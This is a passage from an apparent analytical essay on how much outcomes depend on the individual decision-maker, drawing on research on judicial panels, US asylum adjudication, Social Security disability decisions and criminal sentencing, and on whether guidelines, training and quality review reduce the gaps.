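The latest version of *Judicial Errors* estimates, without assuming particular distributions, that judges would disagree on at least 17% of applications. This is 150% larger than the estimate from existing methods, which must therefore have been about 7%. The 17% appears to cover all pairs of judges, including pairs of one strict and one lenient judge. If so, it should be compared with the 2017 draft's estimate of 23.1% for all pairs, not the 13.2% for equally lenient judges.

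At an average approval rate of 14%, the formula 2p(1 − p) gives a maximum disagreement rate of about 24% in a large court. Evidence from the second round raises the minimum from 7% to 17%. The draft's 23.1% is near the maximum and depends on stronger assumptions, so "at least 17%" is the safer figure to cite.

The new version also finds that judges' decisions improve with experience, get worse with a heavier workload, and are better among judges appointed under a nonpartisan system. In the draft, Norris simulated making the least consistent half of the judges as consistent as the median judge, without changing anyone's approval rate. In the simulation, disagreement between equally lenient judges fell from 13.2% to 8%. A human baseline can therefore change, and an agency that wants more consistent decisions has options besides AI.

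### Judges who sit together

Members of a panel all vote on the same case, so measuring their disagreement does not require a model. Sigstad, in *Monotonicity among Judges* (*American Economic Review*, 2026), used panel votes to test whether judges who are stricter overall are stricter in every case. The study covers more than 2,900 cases from five settings in Norway, Brazil and the United States, according to BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026). In up to half of the cases in which judges disagreed, a judge who was stricter overall voted more leniently than a less strict colleague.

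A case counts as a violation if any judge on the panel votes more harshly than a colleague who is usually stricter. The violation rate was 35% in São Paulo's appeal court, 42% in criminal procedure cases at the US Supreme Court and 49% in a Brazilian superior court, though the last figure is based on only 76 cases. One reversed pair of judges is enough to make a case a violation, and a panel of nine has 36 pairs. Cases with violations had an average of about two reversed pairs on the five-judge panels and about three on the Supreme Court.

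Two São Paulo judges, Castro and Coelho, for example, decided 59 cases together. Coelho was stricter in 14% of the cases and Castro in 3%, so they disagreed in 17%, although their overall rates of voting for the prosecution differed by only about 10 points. Someone who had only those rates and assumed monotonicity, meaning that Coelho was never the more lenient judge, would have missed about two-fifths of their disagreements.

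Reversals were much rarer between the most lenient and strictest judges on a panel. The most lenient judge was the harsher of the two in only 4.3% of the São Paulo cases and 1.1% of the Supreme Court cases. Leniency rankings are therefore a good guide to which of two judges is likely to be more lenient toward an applicant when their rates are far apart, but a poor guide when their rates are close. The lower bound on disagreement is also nearly exact when the rates are far apart, but it can be far below the actual disagreement when they are close.

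Sigstad found that a weaker condition, average monotonicity, usually holds. It requires only that the judges who would vote for the harsher result in a case be stricter on average than those who would not. The condition failed in 4% to 11% of cases in the three courts, and Sigstad concludes that studies using judges' leniency as a natural experiment are still mostly reliable. This supports research on the effects of prison or bail, but it does not help an applicant whose claim two similar judges would decide differently.

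The usual tests for monotonicity did not detect these violations. Sigstad ran them on the São Paulo and Supreme Court votes, treating each vote as if it came from a separate case that the judge had heard alone. The test by Frandsen and colleagues rejected monotonicity when Sigstad pooled the panels, but not when Sigstad ran it panel by panel. The pooled version can reject monotonicity even when it is true. A court that passes these tests may still have many cases in which the usual order of strictness is reversed.

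Panel votes also have a serious weakness, because judges who sit together tend to conform. In São Paulo's three-judge appeals, one judge, chosen at random, writes a preliminary opinion and votes before the other two. These first votes are close to what the judges would do alone. Sigstad applied Fischman's lower bound to them and found that two judges deciding alone would disagree in at least 7% of cases. When they voted on the same panel, they disagreed in 0.6%. If one colleague was 10 percentage points stricter, a judge's chance of voting for the prosecution rose by about 3.5 points.

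Writing a dissent takes time and can damage relations with colleagues, as Rosevear et al. (2024) note in *Dissenting Votes on the Brazilian Supreme Court*, so judges may have reason to go along with a majority they think is wrong. Panel votes therefore understate how often judges would disagree if each decided alone. In São Paulo, they understate it by a factor of more than ten.

Conformity affects Sigstad's violation rates less because they are shares of the visible disagreements. The rates carry over to judges sitting alone if conformity hides the same proportion of reversals as of ordinary disagreements. But panels may hide more of the reversals, because a usually lenient judge may find it harder to argue for a harsh result than a strict judge does. Monotonicity would then fail even more often among judges who sit alone.

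## How much do asylum outcomes depend on who decides?

Most of the evidence about American asylum officers and immigration judges consists of grant rates rather than votes on the same case. *Refugee Roulette*, by Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, is the largest study of those rates. It covers decisions from all four levels of the system, mostly from 1998 to 2005: 133,000 by asylum officers, 140,000 by immigration judges, 126,000 by the Board of Immigration Appeals and 4,215 by the federal courts of appeals.

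To compare similar claims, they focused on up to fifteen countries, such as China, Colombia and Ethiopia, whose nationals often win asylum. They counted as an outlier any decision-maker whose grant rate was more than 50% above or below the office average. If the average is 40%, that means a rate below 20% or above 60%.

### Asylum officers

The share of officers who were outliers by this measure differed greatly among the eight regional asylum offices. It was 2% in an office that granted 62% of these claims and 51% in one that granted 26%. Part of this gap arises because the measure allows a wider range around a higher average. An officer in the first office has to grant more than 93% or less than 31% of claims to count as an outlier, while in the second the thresholds are 39% and 13%. However, two offices with similar averages also differed. Outliers made up 6% of officers in the office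 that averaged 35%, and 35% of officers in the one that averaged 38%.

Supervisors reviewed each of these decisions before the applicant received it. Even so, in the least consistent office, one officer granted none of 273 Chinese claims, while a colleague granted 68% of 150. Officers in an office that looked consistent overall could also disagree about a single country. In one region, about one officer in eleven was an outlier across all the countries studied, but officers' grant rates for Indian applicants ranged from 3% to 88%. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues suggest that these officers may have disagreed about how much persecution there was in India, or how much fraud.

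### Judges in the same building

For the immigration courts, the study compared judges in the same court who heard applicants of the same nationality between January 2000 and August 2004. The table includes only judges who decided at least 50 such claims.

| Court and nationality | Lowest grant rate | Highest grant rate | Court average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Albanian | 5% | 96% | 67% |
| San Francisco, Indian | 3% | 84% | 52% |
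| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 81% | 36% |
| Miami, Colombian | 5% | 88% | 30% |

Chance cannot explain gaps this large. The two Miami judges decided 426 and 334 Colombian claims, so the standard errors of their rates are only about one and two percentage points. But these gaps are between the most extreme judges in each court. Fischman estimates that two randomly chosen New York judges would disagree on at least 28.8% of Chinese claims, which is a better guide to how much the choice of judge matters for a typical applicant.

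An asylum decision involves two judgments: whether the applicant's story is true, and whether it would qualify for asylum if it were. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues expected experienced officials to differ little on whether a story would qualify and rather more on whether it was true. Both judgments arose in a recent Chicago case, in which a gay Venezuelan man testified that police officers had kidnapped and sexually assaulted him. Fitzpatrick, Cardona-Maguigad and Chen report in *It's Nearly Impossible to Get Asylum in Chicago Immigration Court* that the judge doubted that two officers and their victim could have fitted on one motorcycle, and also concluded that the officers had acted out of a personal grudge. Another judge could plausibly have disagreed on either point, and grant rates do not show which kind of disagreement is more common.

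Gaps between courts are harder to interpret than gaps between judges in the same court. Chinese applicants won 7% of their cases in Atlanta and 76% in Orlando. Both courts follow the precedents of the same federal appeals court, so precedent doesn't explain the gap. But the applicants and their lawyers may have differed between the two cities.

### Appeals

Appeals did not even out these differences. The Board kept no statistics on how individual members decided, so neither the researchers nor the Board could compare members. In 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft let single members decide most appeals, often without a written opinion, and cut the size of the Board. The share of asylum appeals that ended in the applicant's favour fell from 37% in fiscal 2001 to 11% in fiscal 2005.

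In the federal courts of appeals, asylum applicants' chances depended on where they lived. In 2004 and 2005 the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and neighbouring states, sent 1.9% of asylum cases back to the Board, while the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, sent back 36.1%. Immigration courts in the two circuits had similar grant rates, so unusually harsh immigration judges apparently don't explain the Seventh Circuit's higher rate. Judges also differed more within some circuits than others. The Third and Sixth Circuits both sent back about 12% of cases, but one of sixteen judges was an outlier in the Third and seven of thirteen were in the Sixth.

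### Lawyers and judges' backgrounds

Applicants with a lawyer won 45.6% of their cases before immigration judges, and those without one won 16.3%. Clients of Georgetown University's law clinic won 89%. Some of this difference is probably because lawyers turn down weak cases, but lawyers also find witnesses, obtain documents and know what proof the court requires. But representation does not explain the differences between judges. TRAC's *Asylum Disparities Persist, Regardless of Court Location and Nationality* compared judges using only applicants who had lawyers, and the gaps were generally still too large to be due to chance.

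Female immigration judges granted 53.8% of claims and male judges 37.3%. Their earlier careers might partly explain the gap, since more of the men had worked in immigration enforcement. Judges with no enforcement experience granted 48.2% of claims, and those with eleven years or more granted 31.3%. But among judges who had never worked in enforcement, women still granted 59.4% and men 39.6%. Gender also had an effect in regressions that held other recorded factors constant. Among asylum officers there was almost no difference, with women granting 41% of claims and men 44%.

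These correlations are national, but courts assign cases at random only among their own judges. If women judges tend to work in cities where claims are stronger, that would explain some of the gap. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues do not say whether the men or the women were more often right.

### Adjusting for differences between cases

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, used statistical adjustment instead of relying on random assignment. Its report *U.S. Asylum System* (2008) covered the 19 courts that handled almost 90% of asylum cases from October 1994 to April 2007. GAO identified nine factors that affected outcomes, including nationality, representation, the date of the decision, and the judge's gender and experience. After it adjusted for all nine, affirmative applicants were still 12 times more likely to win asylum in San Francisco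 than in Atlanta. In 14 of the 19 courts, affirmative applicants were at least four times more likely to win before the most lenient judge than before the strictest.

GAO published a second study in 2016, covering fiscal years 2008 to 2014. It estimated that the chance of being granted asylum, for an applicant with average recorded characteristics, would vary from judge to judge by 47 percentage points for an affirmative claim and 57 for a defensive one. From court to court, the chance would vary by 29 and 38 points, respectively.

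As TRAC notes, GAO had no measure of the merits of each claim, so its adjustments could not rule out that some judges received stronger cases. Random assignment would solve that problem if it were always used, but a 2006 GAO report quoted by Ramji-Nogales and colleagues describes exceptions. Administrators could assign some cases by hand to even out workloads, and cases that returned to the court generally went back to the same judge. TRAC's *Judge Yvan Eugene Murad* (2026), one of its reports on individual judges, warns that specialised dockets or hearing locations can also give judges in the same court different kinds of cases.

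These exceptions could explain a moderate gap but not the largest ones. Suppose two equally lenient judges in Miami each granted 90% of strong claims and 5% of weak ones. For their overall grant rates to be 88% and 5%, about 98% of one judge's claims would have to be strong and all of the other's weak. That might happen if one judge heard only detained applicants, but Ramji-Nogales and colleagues excluded Miami's detention court and, as far as they could, other detained cases. Two methods with different weaknesses therefore support the conclusion that a large part of the difference comes from the judges.

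### Did training reduce the gaps?

In 2006 Attorney General Alberto Gonzales ordered the immigration courts to respond to TRAC's first report on differences between judges. In their review, the courts blamed "a relatively small number of judges" and promised more training, mentoring and supervision. TRAC compared the years before and after and found that the differences between judges had shrunk in ten of the fifteen busiest districts.

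They then grew again. Between fiscal 2008–2010 and fiscal 2011–2016, the gap between the highest and lowest denial rates widened in 12 of the 16 courts that TRAC compared. In Newark it rose from 32 to 83 percentage points, while in New York it fell from 64 to 57. TRAC puts the average increase at 27%, but the gaps it lists average 36.9 points in the first period and 50.5 in the second, which is an increase of 37%. (Dividing the rise by the later figure instead of the earlier one gives 27%.)

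Some of this increase may come from the method. The second period is twice as long, so more judges had time to decide enough cases to be included, and a larger group tends to have more extreme judges. The longer period also mixes judges who served in different years. TRAC suspected that pressure to clear the backlog had made judges less consistent, but said the evidence did not establish this. The earlier improvement is equally hard to credit to training, because every court had the reforms, which left no comparison group.

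The gap between judges on the same court can change quickly. TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges*, which covers fiscal 2016 to 2021, names Sacramento as a court where the choice of judge may matter less. In TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), which covers the six years to August 2025, Sacramento's judges were 84.2 percentage points apart, the fourth-widest gap in the country.

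### Predicting the outcome from the judge

If outcomes depend heavily on the judge, it should be possible to predict the result of a case knowing only who will decide it. Matt Dunn, Levent Sagun, Hale Şirin and Daniel Chen tested this in *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions* (2017). Their machine-learning model used only the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality, and predicted the outcome with about 80% accuracy on the day a case opened. In another 2017 study, Chen and Jess Eagel added more information, including recent trends in decisions, and reached 82% accuracy on nearly half a million hearings.

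The two Miami judges show why this works. If they had equal numbers of Colombian cases, their combined grant rate would be 46.5%, and someone who always guessed "refused" would be right 53.5% of the time. Someone who knew which judge had each case could guess "refused" for one judge and "granted" for the other, and would be right 91.5% of the time. This 38-point improvement measures how much the judge's identity matters. Accuracy alone doesn't measure this, because a program that always predicted refusal would have been about 94% accurate in June 2026.

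### The fall in grant rates in 2025 and 2026

The national asylum grant rate fell from 38.2% in August 2024 to 19.2% in August 2025 and 5.5% in June 2026, according to TRAC. *Trump Admin Ends "Era of Amnesty" in Immigration Courts*, in The New American, quotes official figures that show the same trend, with rates of 45.7% in fiscal 2024, 24.4% in fiscal 2025 and 8.8% in the first half of fiscal 2026. Other forms of protection made up little of the difference. TRAC found that judges refused asylum but granted some other relief in only 0.4% of cases in June 2026.

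The decline started before Donald Trump returned to office. TRAC saw no break in the trend when the administration changed, at least up to August 2025. Several later developments lowered the rate further or made it likely to fall.

In fiscal 2025 and 2026, 279 immigration judges were fired or resigned, about 38% of those employed at the end of fiscal 2024. Many of the fired judges had been among the most lenient. In San Francisco, 11 of 12 fired judges had granted asylum or other relief in more than 90% of cases (Cottrell, 2025, *How firing 57% of the bench remade SF's immigration court*). The New York judges fired on 1 December 2025 had an average asylum grant rate of 85.5% (Schuettler, 2025, *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates*).

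The remaining judges and the new ones also worked under different instructions. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Immigration Judges Pushed to Deny Asylum in New Training* (2026) summarises press reports that senior officials told new judges to grant asylum only in rare circumstances. More than two dozen judges told The New York Times (2026) that they felt consistent pressure to order deportations or risk losing their jobs. Among long-serving judges who refused a larger share of claims in fiscal 2026 than in fiscal 2021, the average increase was 33 percentage points, according to TRAC.

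Firing a court's most lenient judges lowers the top of its range of grant rates. Pressure on all judges to deny more claims may not narrow the range at first. If two judges with grant rates of 80% and 40% both drop by 30 points, they are still 40 points apart. The gap narrows only when the stricter judge's rate is close to zero and the other's keeps falling.

TRAC's tables do not show the extent of this change, because they compare judges over six years. In San Francisco, judges' grant rates for the period ending in August 2025 ranged from 4.8% to 97.1%, but those figures include many decisions from before the decline. At the June 2026 grant rate, however, judges could disagree on at most about one case in ten.

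When judges grant very few claims, the gap between their grant rates can be small in percentage points but large in relative terms. In TRAC's 2016 comparison, twelve of 48 courts had a gap of less than 10 percentage points between their strictest and most lenient judges. In six of those twelve, every judge denied more than 90% of claims. Denial rates in El Paso ranged from 93.7% to 99.4%, a gap of only 5.7 points. But the most lenient judge there granted 6.3% of claims and the strictest 0.6%, so an applicant was about ten times as likely to win before the most lenient judge.

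The choice of judge therefore probably changes fewer outcomes now than it did in 2021, mainly because most judges refuse nearly everyone. These figures don't show that judges have come to agree about which claims deserve asylum.

### Canada and Europe

Grant rates also vary widely between individual members of Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board, which decides claims at the first stage, before the court reviews that Norris and Rehaag studied. Sean Rehaag has published these rates for years. Members often specialise in particular countries, so their caseloads are not random. Rehaag allows for this by calculating the grant rate each member would have if they granted claims from each country at the national average rate for that country. If half of a member's claims come from a country with an 80% grant rate and half from one with a 20% rate, the expected rate is 50%. A member who grants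 10% of those claims is 40 percentage points below the expected rate. The calculation does not account for differences between claims from the same country.

In Europe the best-known gaps are between states. The European Commission reported that in the first nine months of 2015, the share of Afghan applicants who received protection ranged from about 6% in Bulgaria to almost 100% in Italy. These figures do not measure disagreement among officials in the same country, because national policy could produce the gap even if those officials agreed almost perfectly. Afghans who stayed in Bulgaria may also have differed from those who reached Italy, which could explain the gap too. The gap still matters to applicants whose claims depend on which border they crossed, but training individual officials would not close it.

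Germany is a better test because one federal agency decides claims nationwide under the same law. Lisa Riedel and Gerald Schneider found in 2017 that acceptance rates still differed considerably between states. National policy cannot explain this variation, but differences between regional offices and their applicants might.

### How much inequality to accept

Stephen Legomsky, a scholar of immigration law, replied to *Refugee Roulette* in *Learning to Live with Unequal Justice* (2007). He agreed that consistency matters, but argued that the strongest ways of enforcing it would damage other values, especially judges' freedom to decide cases without fear of their superiors. In his view, keeping judges independent means accepting some inequality.

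Ramji-Nogales and colleagues accept part of this argument. They oppose quotas, such as requiring every judge to grant between 40% and 45% of claims, because nobody knows the right percentage and conditions abroad change. They also say that an unusual grant rate should lead to a closer look at a judge's work, not to punishment. The firings of 2025 illustrate Legomsky's concern, since removing a court's most lenient judges makes grant rates more alike among those who remain, whether or not the removed judges had been deciding correctly.

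But judges can be independent without differing as much as those in Miami. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommend more careful hiring, regular training and better appeals, all of which leave judges free to decide each case. At one asylum office they studied, which had no quota, most of the 31 officers granted between 25% and 50% of claims. Training and review by supervisors may have made these officers more consistent, though the least consistent office had both too.

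## How much do disability decisions vary between decision-makers?

The Social Security Administration (SSA) received more than 2.5 million disability claims in fiscal 2016, far more than the number of people who apply for asylum. In the early 1980s, it gave thousands of real files to new decision-makers who did not know the original result, and counted how often the decision changed. The immigration courts have not done this. The counts show how much disagreement a person can miss by looking only at grant rates.

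### Where judgment enters

Examiners and administrative law judges work through the same five questions, which GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017) describes:

1. Is the claimant earning more than a set amount? If so, the claim fails.
2. Is the impairment severe, and will it last at least a year or end in death? If not, the claim fails.
3. Does the impairment match or equal one on an official list? If so, the claim succeeds.
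4. Can the claimant still do his or her past work? If so, the claim fails.
5. Can the claimant do other work that exists in significant numbers in the national economy? If so, the claim fails, and if not, it succeeds.

The first question is mostly arithmetic. The last two depend on the claimant's "residual functional capacity", meaning what the claimant can still do despite the impairment, such as how long they can stand or concentrate. Decision-makers have to infer this from medical records, doctors' opinions and the claimant's own account of pain or fatigue, which they may or may not believe. Judges made 80% of their awards and 62% of their refusals at the fifth question.

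The Appeals Council, the agency's final stage, normally conducts a narrower review. It checks whether the judge made a legal error or abused their discretion, and whether the decision is supported by "substantial evidence", meaning enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the judge's conclusion. It can therefore uphold a decision that its own members would not have made.

### Differences between judges

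GAO analysed about 3.3 million hearing decisions on adult claims from fiscal 2007 to 2015. The allowance rates of a strict judge (at the 5th percentile) and a lenient one (at the 95th) were 55 percentage points apart. To separate the judges from their caseloads, GAO fitted a model of this form:

log-odds of an award = recorded features of the case + judge + hearing office + diagnosis

The recorded features included the claimant's age, education and work history, whether they had a representative, the judge's experience, and unemployment in the claimant's state. The model estimates how much judges differ after allowing for chance, so small caseloads don't inflate the spread as they do in raw rates.

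For a typical claim, meaning one that was average on every other factor in the model, the chance of an award was 42% before the strict judge and 88% before the lenient one, a gap of 46 points. For the middle half of judges, the chance ranged from 59% to 79%. GAO's estimates imply that the chance would differ by about 16 points on average between two judges drawn at random. By the reasoning used earlier for asylum, two such judges would disagree on at least 16% of typical claims and at most about 43%.

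The records did not show how severe each impairment was or how physically demanding the claimant's past work had been. Random assignment largely makes up for this missing information. GAO left out most kinds of cases that offices do not assign at random. It also left out about a million dismissals, many of them because the claimant withdrew or did not appear. If claimants give up more often before strict judges, as they do in the immigration courts, leaving out dismissals makes judges look more alike than they are.

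The choice of judge mattered about as much as the recorded diagnosis. The standard deviation of the log-odds was 0.72 across judges and 0.71 across diagnoses. TRAC's *Social Security Awards Depend More on Judge than Facts* argues that in many offices the judge often matters more than the facts. GAO's model can't establish that, because the facts of a case include the severity of an illness as well as the diagnosis. But it supports TRAC's other conclusion, that the disagreement extends beyond a few extreme judges.

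The 46-point gap combines nine years of decisions. The yearly gap narrowed from 50 points in 2007 to 45 in 2015, though GAO could not determine whether the change was statistically significant. The change looks much larger in odds: a claimant's odds of winning were about 18 times higher before the lenient judge than before the strict one in 2007, and about 8 times higher in 2015. The two measures differ because judges granted most claims in 2007, so lenient judges' grant rates were already close to 100% and the gap in points could not get much wider. The gap in points better indicates how many claimants would get a different result.

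SSA officials credited training and quality reviews. Those reforms applied nationwide, so there was no comparison group, and other things changed too. The average allowance rate fell from 70% in 2008 to 55% in 2015, and newer judges were stricter. The odds of an award were 1.5 times higher with judges appointed in the late 1990s than with those appointed after 2010.

### A 91% judge and a 21% judge

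The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) gives more recent figures for the 1,062 judges who each disposed of more than 200 cases in fiscal 2023. They allowed 57% of claims on average, with individual rates from 6% to 95%. The number of judges with rates above 70% had fallen by two-thirds since fiscal 2010.

In one office, one judge allowed 91% of claims and another allowed 21%. If their caseloads were similar, the two would disagree on at least 70% of any claims they both decided. However, the rates are not adjusted for differences between cases, and some judges hear cases for more than one office, so the caseloads may have differed. The rates also exclude dismissals. One judge with a rate of 88% decided 160 claims and dismissed another 113, so only about half of that judge's cases ended in an award.

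The Inspector General examined the judges with the 12 highest and 12 lowest allowance rates and interviewed 27 employees about why the rates differed. Twelve of the employees said that judges interpret the same evidence differently. Others mentioned access to health care and the kinds of work people do locally. Those two factors could explain differences between offices, but they poorly explain a 70-point gap within one office. The Inspector General also said that 17 of the 24 judges "generally aligned" with their offices, which seems to mean only that the judge and the office were on the same side of the national average. For example, a judge in Greensboro, North Carolina, who allowed 95% of claims counts as aligned with an office that averaged 61%.

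According to the Inspector General, the Appeals Council concluded that the 24 judges' decisions were "generally accurate". Most of the judges had an "agree rate" above 70%, meaning that in more than 70% of their reviewed decisions, the Council found that substantial evidence supported the decision and no legal error justified changing the result or sending the case back. This is a weak test of accuracy, because the Council could uphold opposite decisions on the same evidence. Suppose a claimant's own doctor says she can sit for two hours a day and the agency's doctor says six. One judge could believe the first doctor and grant the claim, while another could believe the second and refuse it, and the Council could uphold either decision.

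The Council also sees few awards. GAO found that only 2.6% of requests for review in fiscal 2016 concerned wholly or partly favourable decisions. The Greensboro judge refused about 13 of 244 claims, so that judge's agree rate would be almost no help in assessing the other 231. The Council had reviewed between two and 159 decisions from each of the 24 judges.

If the 91% judge and the 21% judge had similar claims and neither was ever wrong, the law must allow either result in at least 70% of those claims. If each was wrong in a tenth of cases, the law must still allow either result in at least half.

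SSA staff had also looked more closely at 12 of the 24 judges, reading 35 to 61 decisions by each. They found problems such as conclusions without substantial evidence and incomplete records. The Inspector General did not check these findings or say how common the problems were, but the findings are hard to reconcile with "generally accurate".

### Examiners

In most state offices, a computer assigns new disability claims to examiners in rotation. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work*, used this rotation to study about 2.2 million applications that some 8,700 examiners decided in 2005 and 2006. They compared examiners within the same office and adjusted for the type of impairment, which some offices consider when they assign claims to new examiners. They estimate that the choice of examiner could change the first decision for 60% of applicants,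 and the final result after any appeals for 23%.

Neither figure is the chance that two examiners would disagree. Maestas and colleagues found that applicants were 2.3 percentage points more likely to eventually receive benefits if their examiner's allowance rate was 10 points higher. The 23% comes from extending that relationship to compare an examiner who allows nobody with one who allows everybody. Nearly all examiners had rates between 17% and 64%, and across that range the choice of examiner could change the final result for only 11% of applicants. If the average examiner in each office had decided every claim there, the final result would have changed for about 2% of applicants and the first decision for about 5%.

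These estimates assume monotonicity, meaning that a lenient examiner would allow every applicant a stricter one would. The 2% and 5% therefore measure only the effect of leniency, not pattern noise. Maestas and colleagues found some support for the monotonicity assumption, since examiners who were lenient on one type of impairment tended to be lenient on others.

The examiner has less effect on the final result because three-quarters of the refused applicants who appealed to a judge eventually won benefits. But about a third of those refused did not appeal that far, and claims that reached a judge took an average of 811 days in all. Among applicants whose final result depended on the examiner, receiving benefits lowered the employment rate two years later by 28 percentage points.

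### The same files decided twice

Maestas and colleagues cite earlier research on variation in disability decisions, including a 1981 study by Gallicchio and Bye, but say those studies are hard to compare with their own because the methods and caseloads differ. *The Bellmon Report* (Social Security Administration, 1982) gives the most detailed results from files that were decided a second time. It covers a review of judges' decisions that Congress ordered because judges were overturning so many refusals.

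The agency drew a sample of 3,600 recent decisions by judges. Its own examiners and doctors decided every file again under the rules that bind state examiners. The Appeals Council then decided 2,183 of the files from scratch under the rules that bind judges, instead of its usual test. Neither group knew the earlier decisions. The judges had allowed 64% of the claims, the Council would have allowed 48%, and the examiners would have allowed 13%.

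Much of the gap between judges and examiners came from different rules and procedures, not from inconsistency among people doing the same job. For example, in 18% of their decisions, judges awarded benefits to people they considered unable to do even sedentary work. The examiners' rules had no such category, on the assumption that anyone so limited would match an impairment on the official list. Judges also gave more weight to the opinion of the claimant's own doctor.

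The judges and the Council were supposed to apply the same standards. The report sorted the judges into three groups by their usual allowance rates. The last column here is calculated from its results:

| Judges' usual allowance rate | Judges allowed | Council allowed | Council disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–55% | 50% | 47% | 27% |
| 56–70% | 65% | 51% | 27% |
| 71–100% | 81% | 46% | 42% |
| All judges | 64% | 48% | 31% |

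The Council allowed about the same share of claims from strict judges as from lenient ones, which suggests that both groups had received similar claims. The differences between their allowance rates therefore came mainly from the judges.

In the first row, the strict judges and the Council had allowance rates only 3 points apart, yet they disagreed on 27% of claims. The Council refused 30% of the claims these judges had allowed and allowed 24% of those they had refused, and the two kinds of disagreement nearly cancelled out in the overall rates. A researcher who had only the allowance rates and assumed monotonicity would have estimated the disagreement at 3%.

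Some of this disagreement may have arisen because the judges had usually met the claimant and the Council had not. To test this, the agency removed the claimant's testimony from 1,000 of the files and gave them to 48 other judges, who allowed 46%, compared with 63% originally. When the agency also removed all evidence added since the examiners' last decision, another group of judges allowed 31%. These judges knew that nobody's benefits depended on their answers, which may have affected the results. Still, a person or machine that reads only the file lacks information that seems to change many decisions.

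The Social Security Administration treated the Council's decisions as correct and concluded that the most lenient judges made the most mistakes. But a judge who allows 81% of claims must often disagree with a Council that allows about half, whichever is right. The agency began its new reviews with awards made by judges and offices with high allowance rates, and did not plan to review refusals. Such reviews can make judges more alike by making the lenient ones stricter, without showing that the strict ones were right.

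### Replacing judgment with a grid

SSA had already tried to reduce inconsistency at the fifth question with a set of tables often called the vocational grid. It has separate tables for people who can do medium, light or only sedentary work. The decision-maker finds the row that matches the claimant's age, education and work experience, and the table gives the answer. Federal sentencing guidelines use a similar grid.

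The tables do affect decisions. They favor older claimants, and in GAO's data the odds of an award were 4.3 times as high for claimants aged 55 or over as for those aged 25 to 44. But the decision-maker still has to choose which table to use. If one judge finds that a 52-year-old can do light work and another finds she can do only sedentary work, the tables can lead to opposite decisions even though both judges apply them perfectly. The tables are also binding only when the claimant's limits are purely ones of strength. For claimants with mental disorders or sensory impairments, they are often only a guide.

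In the 1982 review, when a judge allowed a claim under one of these rules, the Council allowed it on the same basis only 38% of the time. In GAO's data, the gap between strict and lenient judges was 49 points for claims decided at the last two questions, slightly more than the 46 points for all claims. This does not prove the grid failed, because claims that reach those questions are harder and GAO had no comparable figures from before the grid. But a rule can make decisions consistent only if people agree on the facts they apply it to. An algorithm that relied on a judge's estimate of what a claimant can do would have the same limitation.

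### Does quality review help?

Another approach is to check decisions and tell judges about their mistakes. Starting in 2009, SSA added five kinds of quality review for hearing decisions, and it spent at least $23.7 million on them in fiscal 2015. GAO found that SSA had not systematically evaluated whether the reviews worked. SSA had also stopped publishing a measure of the accuracy of hearing decisions in fiscal 2009, when it moved the judges who did the checking back to hearing cases.

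Better evidence comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides appeals about veterans' benefits. According to GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002), the veterans' department acknowledged that equally competent officials could often reach different decisions on the same evidence, but it did not measure how much decisions varied.

For nearly 15 years, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals randomly selected 5% to 10% of its judges' draft opinions for review by full-time staff attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before issuing it. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used records of almost 600,000 cases to compare reviewed and unreviewed drafts. Because selection was random, the two groups should have differed only in the review. The study found that review had no appreciable effect on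 how often claimants appealed or how often their appeals succeeded.

They attribute the failure to the programme's second purpose, producing an accuracy score for the Board. The Board reported an accuracy rate of 94%, according to Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans* (2019). Every error the attorneys recorded would have lowered that figure, so the Board had a reason to define errors narrowly. David Ames, a co-author who had worked at the Board, called the score "essentially arbitrary" and said the attorneys could have been reducing errors instead.

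The experiment would have missed any improvement shared equally by both groups, which could have happened if judges wrote all their drafts more carefully because any of them might be selected. Ho and colleagues also did not test whether judges became more consistent with one another. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that review works because it finds mistakes. GAO later recommended that the Board monitor whether judges correct the errors that reviewers point out, and still listed that recommendation as open after a June 2024 update.

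## How much do criminal sentences vary between judges, and do guidelines help?

Rules have been tested more thoroughly in criminal sentencing than in disability benefits. The federal guidelines took effect in 1987 and bound judges until 2005, so researchers can compare sentences before, during and after that period. Before the guidelines, researchers also asked judges to sentence identical written cases, to measure how much they disagreed and what kind of disagreement the guidelines would have to reduce.

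### The same case, different sentences

In the spring of 1974, 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont read identical presentence reports, the files that probation officers prepare on convicted offenders, and gave a sentence for each. Partridge and Eldridge (1974) chose 20 real cases typical of those courts' work and analysed the sentences in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*. The table gives the prison terms in five of the cases, without the fines. The twelfth sentence from each end roughly marks off the harshest and most lenient quarters.

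| Case | Most severe | 12th most severe | Median | 12th most lenient | Most lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 20 years | 15 years | 10 years | 8 years | 3 years |
| Bank robbery | 18 years | 15 years | 10 years | 7½ years | 5 years |
| Selling narcotics | 10 years | 5 years | 5 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| Income tax offence | 3 years | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months |
| Moving stolen securities | 3 years | 6 months | Probation | Probation | Probation |

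In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether to send the offender to prison. When Partridge and Eldridge excluded the five harshest and five most lenient sentences in each case, the judges still disagreed in 12.

The prison terms exaggerate the differences in time served, because a parole board could release most prisoners after a third of their sentence. In the extortion case, the offender would have become eligible for parole after one year under the most lenient sentence and after six years and eight months under the harshest. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, cite a later reanalysis that attributed much of the apparent disagreement to judges' different assumptions about how long a prisoner would serve. Those assumptions could explain why one judge chose ten years and another fifteen, but they are a poor explanation for why one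 chose prison and another probation.

Other experiments also found wide disagreement. In one, published in 1977, William Austin and Thomas Williams gave five hypothetical cases to 47 judges, whose sentences varied widely in length, according to Anderson and colleagues.

### Harsh judges and lenient judges

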